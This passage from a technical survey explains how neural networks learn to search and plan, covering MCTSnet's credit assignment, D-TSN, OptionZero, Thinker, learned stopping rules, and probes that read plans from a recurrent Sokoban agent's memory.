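This loss penalises unreliable searches. Suppose half of a network's searches from a position give the teacher's move a probability of 0.9, and the other half give it 0.1. The average loss is (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 ≈ 1.20. A network that gives the move a probability of 0.5 every time has a loss of 0.69, although both networks choose the move equally often.

In their slides on the paper, Minghan Li and Ignavier Ng ask why one would train a network to copy MCTS's moves if MCTS already finds good ones. One answer is that the trained network needs far fewer simulations when it plays. Guez and colleagues also chose imitation so they could study the new architecture without the added difficulty of reinforcement learning. They note that another solver could have supplied the moves, and that the design could be extended to reinforcement learning, for instance by alternating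 between search and training as AlphaZero does.

Imitation affects what kind of search the network learns. A simulation lowers the training loss if it makes the network more confident in the teacher's move. Many Sokoban levels have several solutions that push the boxes in different orders, so a simulation that finds a good alternative to the teacher's solution can raise the loss by shifting probability to another move. MCTSnet learns to predict what a much larger search would do, which is closely related to solving the puzzle but not identical to it. To measure actual play, Guez and colleagues ran the network on random levels during training and counted how many it solved.

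### Why the choice of path needs REINFORCE

Once a search has chosen its paths, the rest of the computation is an ordinary neural network. Errors in the final probabilities can pass back through the readout network, the chain of backups and the embedding network, as they do in TreeQN. Ordinary training can't pass them back through the choice of path, because it needs the output to change smoothly with the probability of each choice. If training raises the probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.51, a typical search will still make the same choices and produce the same output. Occasionally a search will go left where it would have gone right, and its tree and output will change abruptly.

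The probability of each path does change smoothly, however, and so does the average loss over all paths. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe how to train any computation that mixes random choices with differentiable steps in this way. Write L(z) for the loss after a search with choices z, and π(z) for the probability of those choices. The average loss is

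ℓ = Σ π(z) L(z)

where the sum runs over all possible searches. A change in the weights can alter both factors. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which gives the rate of change with respect to each weight. Because ∇π(z) equals π(z) ∇log π(z), the gradient of the average loss is

∇ℓ = E[ ∇L(z) + L(z) ∇log π(z) ]

The first term is the ordinary gradient through the network with the paths held fixed. The second is the REINFORCE term, which requires only the loss of a finished search and the probabilities of the choices that led to it, so a program can estimate it from a single search.

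Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the second term changes the simulation policy in proportion to −L(z) ∇log π(z). Because the loss is never negative, this term makes the choices in almost every sampled search less likely. It lowers the probability of bad searches more than that of good ones, and since probabilities must add up to 1, good searches become more likely in the long run. However, the signal from a single search is very noisy.

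The number of choices makes this problem worse. In a search with 25 simulations and four moves per state, the simulation policy makes at least 48 choices if the tree is as broad as possible, and 300 if every simulation extends the same line of play. All of these choices receive the same final loss, so even if only three led to a useful discovery, training reinforces or discourages the others to the same extent. It takes many examples for this noise to cancel out. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates often grows in proportion to the number of random variables.

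### Credit for each simulation

Guez and colleagues reduced the noise by using a property of MCTSnet's search: the readout network can be applied after any simulation, not only the last. The loss after m simulations, ℓ_m, shows how good the network's answer would have been if the search had stopped there. The reward for simulation m is the drop in loss that it produced:

r_m = ℓ_(m−1) − ℓ_m

With ℓ₀ set to 0, all the intermediate losses cancel when the rewards are added together, and the total is −ℓ_M, the negative of the final loss. Plain REINFORCE multiplies every choice's ∇log π by this total. But the choices made in simulation m cannot have affected the rewards of earlier simulations, so they should receive credit only for what came afterwards:

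R_m = r_m + r_(m+1) + … + r_M = ℓ_(m−1) − ℓ_M

The part of the weight update that trains the simulation policy then becomes proportional to

Σ R_m ∇log π(z_m)

where z_m stands for the choices in simulation m and the sum runs over all simulations. A positive R_m makes those choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average update. Suppose the simulation policy goes left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, and that of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p). Weighted by the probability of each choice, they sum to p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0. The average is still zero if both are multiplied by any number fixed before the choice, so including the earlier rewards would only add noise.

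The printed formulas for this scheme have the wrong sign. They contradict the loss gradient that Guez and colleagues give just before them, and implementing them as printed would make helpful choices less likely. Training did improve the simulation policy, so the error is probably only in the text. Mittal and Lee later used the scheme in a different search network, with signs that match the gradient.

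Suppose the losses after four simulations are 2.0, 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9. A loss of 2.0 means the network gives the teacher's move a probability of e^(−2.0), or about 0.14. The last two columns of the table use a discount γ, explained below.

| Simulation | Loss afterwards | Probability of the teacher's move | Reward r_m | Return R_m (γ = 1) | Return (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.14 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.73 |
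| 2 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Plain REINFORCE would assign a return of −0.9 to every choice in the search, even though the search tripled the probability of the teacher's move. The new scheme gives simulations 2, 3 and 4 returns of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The first simulation's large negative reward does no harm, because that simulation only embeds the root and contains no choices to train.

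The third simulation shows why assigning credit remains difficult. It made the answer slightly worse, but it may have opened the branch where the fourth simulation found something important. It should get part of the credit for the later gain only if it did. The loss values don't show whether it did, and the undiscounted return gives it full credit for that gain either way.

Guez and colleagues therefore added a discount, which multiplies later rewards by γ for each simulation that passes. (This γ is separate from the discount factor for rewards in the game.) At γ = 0, each simulation receives only its own reward, so the third simulation's return is −0.1. Russell and Wefald made a similar assumption when they valued each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. A value between 0 and 1 amounts to assuming that the search stops after each simulation with probability 1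 − γ. At γ = 0.5, for example, the second simulation's return is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.55, where 0.4, 0.3 and 1.1 are the total improvements from the start of the second simulation to the end of the second, third and fourth.

Discounting makes the estimates less noisy but biased, since they no longer average out to the gradient of the final loss. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) treat this trade-off more generally in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*. A common way to reduce noise is to train another network to predict the expected loss, then reward choices for doing better than predicted. MCTSnet instead compares against the loss before each simulation, which requires no additional network. But this comparison doesn't account for how much a typical simulation lowers the loss. If most fourth simulations lower the loss by 1.0, one that lowers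 it by 0.8 still earns a positive return, and only the larger returns of better alternatives will correct this over time.

Finally, Guez and colleagues added a loss term that favours spreading probability over several actions. It keeps the simulation policy from settling on one path before it can discover better ones.

### Does the network use what it finds?

A network can contain a search and still base its decisions on the root position alone, using the rest of the tree only as extra layers of computation. This was a serious possibility for TreeQN. To test whether MCTSnet worked this way, Guez and colleagues trained copies with a sham simulator that returns the same state and a reward of 0 for every action. With 25 simulations, such a copy has as many weights as the real MCTSnet and can perform as much computation, but its simulations provide no new information. It solved fewer levels than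 the real network, so the advantage must come from the states and rewards that the search encounters.

Five members of the same team had used this kind of control a year earlier in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017), which introduced an agent called I2A. I2A simulates one sequence of moves for each possible first move and combines the results with a direct reading of the current position. On the same type of Sokoban level, it also did far better than a copy whose model returned its input unchanged. A version whose model predicted future observations but no rewards learned more slowly, yet came close to the original after 3 billion steps. In Sokoban, simulated positions alone evidently contain most of what a network needs, which fits MCTSnet's use of embedded positions instead of running totals of reward.

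MCTSnet generally reached better results in fewer training steps when it used more simulations. Guez and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of simulations and used the same number in play, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained network would benefit from more simulations than it was trained with. Li and Ng question whether the comparison between networks is fair, presumably because a network with more simulations also does more computation in every training step.

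The gated backup was essential for larger searches. With 10 simulations, it consistently did better than an ordinary network that computed the parent's new vector from scratch. With more than 25 simulations, training with the ordinary network became numerically unstable. The root's vector is updated in every simulation after the first, so small distortions can compound. If each update enlarged the vector by 10%, it would be about 10 times as long after 24 updates and more than 10,000 times as long after 100. The gate lets training begin with updates that barely change the vector. Guez and colleagues observed that the network first reduced the influence of new results and then gradually increased it.

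### Vectors or selection?

MCTSnet solved 84% of levels with 25 simulations per move, while MCTS with a value network solved about 30% with the same number. Guez and colleagues attribute the gain to the vectors, which can carry more information than counts and averages. However, the two programs also select moves differently and were trained to do different things. MCTSnet learned to reproduce the teacher's moves directly, while the MCTS program had only a value network to guide it. Comparing versions of MCTSnet that differ only in their selection rule provides more informative evidence.

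| Selection rule | Does it depend on what the search has found? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every action equally likely | No | Reasonable |
| Basic network, trained with plain REINFORCE | Yes | Better than random |
| Policy prior only (w₁ = 0) | No | Good, but below the best |
| Prior and vectors, trained with the credit scheme | Yes | Best |

The random rule is the most telling case because the network chose its search paths without guidance but still played reasonably well, since it kept the learned vectors, backups and readout. These components can evidently extract much of the useful information from a random search.

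The version with only a policy prior favours moves that look good in a given position, but the results of earlier simulations don't affect its probabilities. Guez and colleagues found that it worked well with the right amount of randomness, although it didn't match the best learned rule. Much of the benefit of good selection therefore comes from general knowledge of which moves are plausible, which AlphaZero's policy prior also supplies. The remaining gain comes from control in the fuller sense, where the search changes course in response to what it finds.

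The I2A results support the same conclusion. Weber, Racanière and colleagues replaced the network that interprets I2A's simulations with a fixed sum of the simulated rewards and an estimate of the final state's value. Both versions used a trained policy to choose the simulated moves and had an accurate model. I2A solved 85% of levels, while the version with the fixed sum performed about as well as an agent without simulations, which solved fewer than 60%. The comparison is imperfect because the simplified agent also lacked I2A's direct reading of the position, and its results come from a single agent instead of an average. Still, the gap is large, and the choice of simulated moves is unlikely to explain it.

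The memory vectors and backups thus probably account for more of MCTSnet's gain than learned selection does. Testing two more versions would settle this, one with memory vectors but UCT selection and one with learned selection but ordinary averages. The published comparisons include neither, and Li and Ng also criticize the lack of a full breakdown by component.

Selection may also have contributed little because it was hard to train. Values of γ below 1 did better at various stages, and their advantage shrank late in training but didn't disappear. Only γ = 1 optimises the true loss, so it should have worked best if the credit scheme gave accurate information about each choice. The best simulation policy instead came from training with a lower γ, which undervalues simulations whose benefits appear only later. A less noisy method might have found a policy that uses some simulations to prepare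 for discoveries several simulations later.

The searches were also small. With four moves per state and 24 new leaves after the root, a random search spends most of its simulations within about three moves of the current position, while the puzzle's solutions take around 60 moves. There are few branches at that depth, so a random search often finds the important ones. In a search with thousands of simulations, most possible paths would be useless, and a poor selection rule would waste a far larger share of its simulations.

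## Learning which nodes to expand and when to stop

MCTSnet relies on a perfect simulator and starts every simulation at the root. The Differentiable Tree Search Network (D-TSN), which Mittal and Lee introduced in 2024, learns its own model and can expand any leaf at any point. It has the same kinds of modules as TreeQN, but it keeps a list of leaves and expands one at a time instead of building a complete tree.

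For each leaf n, D-TSN computes a path value, which is the sum of the predicted rewards on the way from the root plus the predicted value of the leaf:

V̄(n) = r₁ + r₂ + … + V(n)

It uses these path values to pick a leaf, simulates every action there and adds the resulting states to the list. After a fixed number of expansions, usually 10, it carries the values back to the root, taking the maximum over actions at each node. With four actions, ten expansions require 40 predictions and can follow a single line of play ten moves deep, while TreeQN needs 84 predictions to look three moves ahead.

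### Why D-TSN samples its leaves

Ordinary best-first search always expands the leaf with the highest path value, so a tiny change in the network's weights can change the tree and make the loss jump. Suppose a search has one expansion left and two leaves, L after going left and R after going right, with no rewards so far. The network assigns R a value of 1. Expanding L would reveal a state worth 2, the same as the return the agent actually received after going left.

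If the network values L at 1.01, the search expands L and correctly estimates that going left is worth 2, so the squared error is 0. If a small weight change lowers the value of L to 0.99, the search expands R instead. Its estimate for going left stays at 0.99, and the error jumps to (2 − 0.99)² ≈ 1.02. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the slope on either side of the jump doesn't reflect it.

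D-TSN avoids the jump by sampling a leaf at random, with probabilities from a softmax over the path values:

p(n) = exp(V̄(n)) / Σ exp(V̄(m))

The sum runs over all current leaves. Training then minimises the average loss over the trees that the search might build.

| Value of L | Loss if the search takes the best leaf | Probability of sampling L | Average loss with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.5025 | 0.49 |
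| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.4975 | 0.51 |

D-TSN samples which node to expand, so a small change in its parameters changes the average loss only slightly. Training these random choices requires a REINFORCE term, as in MCTSnet, and D-TSN assigns credit to each expansion the way MCTSnet does to each simulation.

MCTSnet has a separate network for choosing where to search, but D-TSN's expansion rule has no parameters of its own and depends only on the learned rewards and values. Training can make the search visit a leaf more often only by raising that leaf's path value relative to the others, and that value may also be used in the final estimate. The rule doesn't favor leaves whose values are uncertain, as UCT does. It is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, like TreeQN's soft backup.

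### Where D-TSN's gain comes from

Mittal and Lee trained all their networks on 1,000 recorded episodes per task, with no further practice. In the navigation task, a robot starts in a central hall on a 20 × 20 grid and has to reach a goal outside without hitting a wall. The training levels had two exits from the hall. Half of the test used levels with only one exit, which often require a longer detour.

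| Network | Success, two exits | Success, one exit | Collisions, one exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| TreeQN, depth 2 | 95.4% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Model-free Q-network | 94.5% | 47.1% | 50.2% |

The three networks perform similarly on the familiar levels, but only D-TSN performs well on the new ones. Mittal and Lee offer an explanation. The recorded robot played optimally and never walked into a wall, so a model trained on its moves may predict that the robot can pass through walls. When D-TSN's search takes a shortcut through a wall during training, the resulting Q-value is too high, and correcting it lowers the values along that branch. The search learns to avoid states that its model predicts badly, much as the policy prior keeps MuZero's search close to familiar play.

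D-TSN's gains were smaller on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. It scored higher than TreeQN in 13 games and higher than the model-free network in 13. Many of its leads over TreeQN were small, such as 6.66 to 6.46 in Chaser. On average, D-TSN scored 0.31 standard deviations above the model-free network, and TreeQN scored 0.22 above it. Mittal and Lee point to larger gains in Climber, CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, where an action can matter much later.

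They also removed parts of the training procedure one at a time.

| Version of D-TSN | Success, one exit | Procgen, standard deviations above the model-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.3% | 0.31 |
| REINFORCE without credit for each expansion | 98.5% | 0.28 |
| No REINFORCE term | 97.7% | 0.29 |
| No error terms for the model | 91.1% | not tested |

The REINFORCE term is the only part of training that adjusts the network specifically to choose better leaves. Removing it raises the failure rate in the maze by 1.6 percentage points, from 0.7% to 2.3%. Removing the terms that compare predicted rewards and abstract states with real ones raises the failure rate by 8.2 points. A similar term brought no benefit in TreeQN, whose agents had far more experience.

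TreeQN had no matching term for abstract states, so the comparison was not quite even. This cannot explain much of the gap, because D-TSN without any model terms still solved 91.1% of the one-exit levels, and a best-first search with separately trained modules solved 86.9%. Most of D-TSN's advantage over TreeQN therefore probably comes from searching selectively and deeper, and much of the rest from training an accurate model together with the search. Training the choice of leaves for its own sake adds little. All of these versions keep the softmax rule, so they do not show how much worse D-TSN would do if it picked leaves without regard to their values.

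TreeQN was also at a disadvantage because it was limited to depth 2; a tree of depth 3 exceeded the graphics card's 11 gigabytes of memory. At depth 2 it took 357 milliseconds per training step on Procgen, compared with 294 for D-TSN with ten expansions and 43 for the model-free network. D-TSN's model is deterministic, so the design does not yet suit tasks with chance events.

### Expanding several moves at once

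A search can also reach further by adding nodes that lie several moves away. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng et al., 2025) gives MuZero an extra network output that predicts one multi-move sequence for each state. The sequence continues as long as its combined probability under the agent's policy stays above one half. If the policy gives each successive move a probability of 0.8, three moves have a combined probability of 0.51 and four have 0.41, so the sequence stops after three. The model then predicts the result of the whole sequence in one step.

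In the agent built by Huang and colleagues, a sequence of moves becomes an additional branch in the tree, and PUCT selects either that branch or a single move. The selection and backup rules are still hand-written, with adjustments to count both kinds of branch correctly. With sequences of up to three moves, the average depth of the tree rose from 14.5 to 20.7 moves, and the agent outscored the MuZero baseline in 20 of 26 Atari games. Its mean score was 1,054% of a human player's, against 923% for the baseline. About three quarters of the sequences it played repeated one action. Scores fell in a few games, including Bank Heist, where Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had too many different sequences to learn.

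### Agents that decide when to simulate

D-TSN and OptionZero search for a number of steps that their designers chose. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced an agent that can stop searching sooner. Before every step of this agent, the Imagination-based Planner, a network called the manager decides whether to act or to simulate another action, and which state to simulate it from. A second network proposes the action, a model predicts its outcome, and a recurrent memory passes the results on to later decisions. The manager is trained with REINFORCE, using a penalty for each simulated action in addition to the penalty for doing badly at the task.

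Pascanu and colleagues tested their agent on a task in which a simulated spaceship has to reach its mothership past five planets whose gravity bends its path. The agent could fire its thrusters three times, with up to two simulated firings before each real one. When the researchers trained new agents with higher penalties for simulating, the agents simulated less and eventually not at all, and they did worse at the task. The agents had therefore learned to weigh the benefit of simulation against the penalty. These results are averages over whole episodes, so they do not show that an agent simulated more in situations that called for it.

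Performance also depended on where each simulation started. One version always simulated from the real state, and another always continued from the last simulated state. A third could choose between the two, which let it build a simple tree, and it did best in the spaceship task. In a preliminary test on small mazes with a perfect model, its reward was about 25% closer to the optimum than that of either alternative. But it could not return to a state partway through an earlier simulated sequence, so to explore a different ending it had to simulate the shared opening moves again.

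*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applied the idea to Sokoban and Atari by turning simulated moves into ordinary actions. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 steps inside a learned model. At each step it picks a move and decides whether to return to the root afterwards. It has to return after five moves in a row, because the model may be unreliable further ahead. Only real moves earn rewards, and any reinforcement learning method can train the agent to make both kinds of move.

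At every step, Thinker gives its agent a summary of the root and the current node, so the agent does not have to track search statistics itself. The summary includes the visit counts and average returns that MCTS would store, the highest return found so far, and the outputs of a trained policy and value network. The agent could in principle use this information to reproduce MCTS, but it learned a different search procedure. In Sokoban, it returned to the root as soon as a simulated push had made the level unsolvable, whereas MCTS always continues to a leaf. It also used both visit counts and returns to choose the real move.

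After 50 million frames of practice, the agent solved about 95% of Sokoban levels. The same reinforcement learning method without the model solved 56.7%, and DRC, a recurrent network with no built-in search, solved 93%. Agents trained with nine simulated steps per move did as well as those trained with 19. Chung and colleagues contrast this with the 2,000 simulations used by the MCTS program that supplied MCTSnet's training moves, though the agent and that program also differ in their networks and training.

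Several variants of Thinker indicate which parts it needs. The agent learned to plan with either the MCTS-style statistics or a memory alone, but failed with neither because it could not recall what its earlier simulations had found. An agent with a memory also failed if it received neither the statistics nor the outputs of the policy and value network. So the agent can replace hand-made summaries with its own, but it seems to need a learned first guess at which states are good. Training the model to predict future states was also critical, which agrees with D-TSN's results. A model like MuZero's, without this training, did much worse.

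In Atari, Thinker reached a median of 261% of human performance over 57 games, compared with 102% for the same method without the model. It helped most in shooting games, where predicting the paths of fast objects is useful. It gave no advantage in Q*bert, where the player makes a meaningful choice only once every five or more actions, so a five-step simulation covers a single choice. Thinker also needs a lot of computation, since the agent makes 20 decisions for every real move, and it uses the same amount on every move.

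### Learning to stop

*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025), a workshop paper, removed this last restriction by adding a "finish search" action and a small penalty for every step. The agent can stop searching at any time, so its decision to stop can depend on what the search has found so far. Wang tested it on knapsack problems, in which the agent must choose, from nine items, the most valuable combination that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The best possible return before penalties is 1.

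With a penalty of 0.002 per step, Dynamic Thinker averaged 3.0 search steps per decision and a return of 0.933 after penalties. The best version with a fixed search length used 9 steps and had a return of 0.900. Fixed lengths of 3 and 4 did worse than 9, so the gain cannot come simply from searching less. The agent must have used its steps where they were most useful. In one version of the task it searched more at the start of an episode, and in another it searched more towards the end.

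Across three versions of the task and a range of penalties, Dynamic Thinker beat the best fixed length in 18 of 23 comparisons. It lost clearly in both tests with the highest penalty, with 1.212 against 1.600 in one of them. A likely reason is that the penalty for an untrained search outweighs its benefit. If the agent then stops early, it gets little practice at searching and never learns how useful a good search would be.

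Muppidi and colleagues studied games that continue while the agent searches, so they did not need an artificial penalty. In Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts keep moving. They first trained an ordinary AlphaZero-style MCTS, then froze it and trained only a small additional network, the gate. The gate receives the game screen, the planner's internal features and its value estimate, and sets the length of the next search at one to four frames. Each frame allows 32 simulations.

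During a four-frame search, the planner's policy network supplies the first three moves without look-ahead. MCTS simulates these moves before searching, so it plans for the state in which its chosen move will take effect. Every search length uses the same average computation per frame, so a better score must come from the timing of the computation.

They also tested the gate in timed versions of the board games Hex and Go. In these games, the position does not change while the player thinks, but thinking uses up the player's clock, and the policy network plays without search once the clock runs out. The scores for both games are averages from head-to-head matches.

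| Task | Trained gate | Best fixed search length |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,370 | 2,149 (three frames) |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 (three frames) |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 (one frame) |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 (128 simulations) |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 (64 simulations) |

In the board games, the gate also beat hand-written rules for managing the clock, the best of which scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. In Tetris, the best fixed search length was three frames, but the gate never used it. It acted within one frame on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement is acceptable, and mostly searched for two or four frames on crowded ones.

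Muppidi and colleagues summarise the gate's behaviour as planning deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained. This summary fits Tetris and Snake but not Pac-Man, where the gate chose the shortest search when a ghost was close and the longest when the ghosts were far away. Danger makes a good move more valuable but also makes delay more harmful, and the gate has to balance the two.

The gate still worked without retraining when the game and the planner ran on separate graphics processors, which made the delays real. But its performance depends heavily on the planner it is used with. In Tetris with a two-frame delay, the best scores of four differently trained planners ranged from 11.4 to 85.0, a much larger difference than that between the gate and a fixed search length. The method also requires a perfect simulator and a short list of search lengths that people choose for each game.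 It trains only the stopping rule, not the other parts of search control.

Other researchers let the agent decide whether to plan at all. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), language-model agents write out a plan only when they choose to, and they are penalized for the length of the text. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a network to choose between a reactive policy and planners that look different distances ahead. The reactive policy consists of several networks, and their uncertainty indicates when the situation is unfamiliar. In five navigation and motion tasks, the combined agent reached its goals faster than agents that always planned or always reacted. Labiosa and Hanna then let the reactive policy learn from the planner's solutions. As the policy improved, the agent used the planner less often and eventually relied on the policy alone.

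## Networks that learn to plan without a built-in search

Labiosa and Hanna's reactive policy learned from a planner. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to plan without one. Three of them had helped build MCTSnet. They used Sokoban again, but removed MCTSnet's simulator, tree, fixed order of backups and teacher. The new network learned only from rewards and solved 99% of test levels.

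### The DRC network

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is built from LSTMs, the gated recurrent units also used in the gated path planning network (GPPN). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with one vector for each square. Each update computes a square's new vector from the old vectors of that square and its neighbours. A DRC stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times before every move, with the same weights each time. Most experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three repetitions, or ticks.

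If s is the content of the memory and i is the encoded picture of the board, the computation before one move is

s ← f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

where f is one pass through the three layers. A small network then converts the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. The memory carries over to the next move, so a long computation can continue over several moves.

The design suits board puzzles, although no part of f has to represent an action, a reward or a simulated position. Information travels one square per layer, up to nine squares before each move. A pooling step also sends every square a summary of the whole board, which lets distant squares affect each other sooner.

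### Results in Sokoban and on grids

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the DRC and six other networks by reinforcement learning on 900,000 Sokoban levels and tested them on new levels. The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections. The flat LSTM has the same layers and ticks as the DRC, but each layer stores a single vector for the whole board.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps | Weights |
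|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% | 2.0 million |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% | 52.6 million |
| Convolutional network | 25% | 92% | 2.1 million |
| I2A | 21% | 84% | 7.8 million |
| Flat LSTM | 5% | 74% | 2.2 million |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% | 3.3 million |
| VIN | 12% | 56% | 0.06 million |

The three designs with built-in planning, I2A, ATreeC and the VIN, all performed worse than an ordinary convolutional network. MCTSnet also solved 84% of levels, but it learned by imitating a strong teacher and had a perfect simulator, so its result isn't directly comparable.

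The VIN did much better at finding routes through 32 × 32 grids with obstacles, the kind of task it was designed for. After a million steps, it solved 80% of the grids, compared with 30% for the DRC and 3% for a convolutional network. After ten million steps, the DRC led with 99%, followed by the VIN with 97% and the convolutional network with 90%. The VIN had about 20,000 weights, and the DRC had more than four million.

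Repeating the same layers mattered less than the name suggests. DRC(9,1), with nine different layers and one tick, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good, and it did better on a harder set of levels (94% against 91.5%). DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, did worse than either. However, even DRC(9,1) reuses its weights from one move to the next, because its memory carries over.

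### Were ATreeC and the VIN at a disadvantage?

ATreeC received the same picture encoder as the DRC, but Farquhar and colleagues had designed its tree to start from a single vector, so the encoded board had to be flattened first. This is probably a serious handicap in Sokoban, because the flat LSTM, which also compresses the board into one vector, solved 25 percentage points fewer levels than the DRC. The flat LSTM is therefore a better comparison for ATreeC, and its lead over ATreeC is 17 points, compared with 42 for the DRC. Guez, Mirza and colleagues also trained ATreeC without the extra error term for predicted rewards that Farquhar and colleagues had used in TreeQN.

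The VIN's problem was more basic, because it computes one value per map cell, but whether a push in Sokoban is good often depends on where the other boxes are. The VIN also had to learn which cells to read its answer from, whereas on the grids it received the agent's position. It had only about 3% as many weights as the DRC.

The procedure favoured the older designs in one respect. The researchers tried 102 settings for the VIN in Sokoban, and they averaged the five best runs for both the VIN and ATreeC. For the DRC, they averaged five independent runs with one setting, although they had tuned that setting on Sokoban.

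The comparison is a reasonable test of how these published designs perform in Sokoban, but it is much weaker evidence about built-in planning in general, because no two networks in the table differ only in whether they have it. I2A's developers had also reported a higher score for it earlier, 90%. Guez, Mirza and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overfitting on a fixed set of levels and partly to training I2A's model alongside the agent instead of beforehand.

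### Behavioural signs of planning

A network that maps positions directly to moves might solve 99% of levels without planning, so Guez, Mirza and colleagues looked for behaviour they would expect from a planner: handling unfamiliar problems, learning from limited data and making good use of extra time.

DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. The smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points, and I2A had lost 34 in the same test.

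When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. The larger network overfitted less, although larger networks often overfit more. This may be because it does roughly three times as much computation per move with only about 17% more weights. With 1,000 training levels, the networks did worse even on the training levels, probably because there were too few easy ones to learn from at the start.

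To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers blocked the agent's moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The DRC then solved about 5% more levels from a medium-difficulty set, which contained levels that a weaker DRC had failed ten times. The flat LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

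### Reading plans from the memory

These tests can't rule out that the network relies on a large collection of good heuristics instead of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a trained DRC(3,3). By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and these sequences influence what it does.

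Researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had just 160 weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle itself. These probes were far more accurate than probes that received the picture of the board instead. When the predictions of the more accurate probes were drawn as arrows, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

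The routes also changed as the network ran. In one handmade level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor. That would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind the box for the next push. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved from tick to tick.

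To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route and edited the memory. A probe has a vector w for each of its possible answers, and adding w to the numbers g stored for a square,

g ← g + w

makes the memory resemble one that contains that answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and push a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded in about 30% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

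Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their edits to box directions changed the push as intended 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. For the agent's own steps, the rates were only 7% and 21%. The plan apparently consists mainly of pushes, and the agent's steps between them matter only when it isn't pushing a box. That would explain why edits to its steps worked so well in handmade levels where it only had to walk somewhere. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

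The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The plans in its memory were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circling. When Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, waiting replaced much of the circling. So although a DRC does a fixed amount of computation per move, its agent learned to delay risky moves until the plan was better. Dynamic Thinker needed a special action to control its search time in this way.

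### How the network builds a route

The probes show which plans the network stores but not how it makes them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this process to individual weights. The three layers of a DRC(3,3) have 96 channels in total, each storing one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels hold parts of the plan. In one of them, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

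Suppose a box stands in square 1 of a corridor and a target lies in square 5. When the network processes the picture, it raises the "push right" number near both objects, say in squares 1 and 4. Certain kernels then extend the route forward, so the high number in square 1 raises the one in square 2, while other kernels extend it backward from square 4 to square 3. This completes the route after one update. A value iteration network would need four repetitions for the same corridor because its information spreads only from the goal.

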